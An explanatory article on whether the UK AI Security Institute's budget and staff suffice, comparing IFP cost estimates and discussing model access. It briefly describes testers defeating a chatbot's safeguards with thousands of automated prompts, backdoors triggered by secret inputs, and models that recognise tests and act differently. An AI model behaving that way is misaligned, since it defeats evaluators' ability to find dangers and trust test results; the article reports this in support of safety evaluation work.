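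Nobody yet knows how to find every backdoor in a model, meaning a secret instruction that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. IFP therefore thinks a government could add many more researchers to work on this before the extra effort stopped being worthwhile.

The opposing view is that AISI does not need to match the companies' spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The New York Times watched four AISI experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, using software that sent it thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. AISI's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in only about six hours. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

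IFP's costing supports this view. It estimated that the American centre would need $84 million a year to carry out everything the government had asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. In the larger budget, computing takes up less than 7%:

- IFP sets computing at 8% of staff costs and overheads, and outside contracts and grants at 10%.
- $84 million ÷ 1.18 = $71 million for staff and overheads
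- $71 million × 8% = $5.7 million for computing

Most of the money would go on staff. At IFP's average of $350,000 per person, plus 10% for overheads, the centre could employ about 185 people. IFP also expects costs to shift over time, since a government can use a well-built test for years and move the engineers who built it to other work.

AISI's £60 million and 200 staff are very close to these figures, which suggests its size is about right for a full evaluation centre. But IFP checked its staffing estimates against AISI, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent. The American centre's tasks also include setting standards and helping American companies abroad.

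Both sides are partly right, because finding a danger is much easier than ruling one out. A tester who gets a bomb recipe from a chatbot has shown that its safeguards can fail, and four people can do that in an afternoon. Showing that nobody can get one would mean testing every plausible method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. AISI is large enough to expose failures in a company's model before launch, but it could not guarantee that a model is safe even with a budget several times larger.

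Institutes also need access to AI models, which money cannot replace. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Center for European Policy Analysis reported that AISI warned Mythos could hack into previously secure infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is far larger than AISI, lacked access to Mythos weeks later, according to IFP.

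AISI's funding probably helped it get access to Mythos, because Anthropic would have had less reason to give the model to an institute without the staff to test it. But Anthropic was free to refuse, so AISI's access is less secure than its budget, which has a published plan to 2030.

It is also unclear how much companies tell AISI about how they develop their models. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safeguards and plans with AISI but keep their training data and methods secret. Without those details, researchers have to infer a model's hidden goals from its behaviour, which is especially difficult if the model can recognise a test and act differently. AISI is studying that problem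 and could use the extra £120 million to assign more researchers to it, but it would still need a company's consent or a new law to see how the company trained its model.
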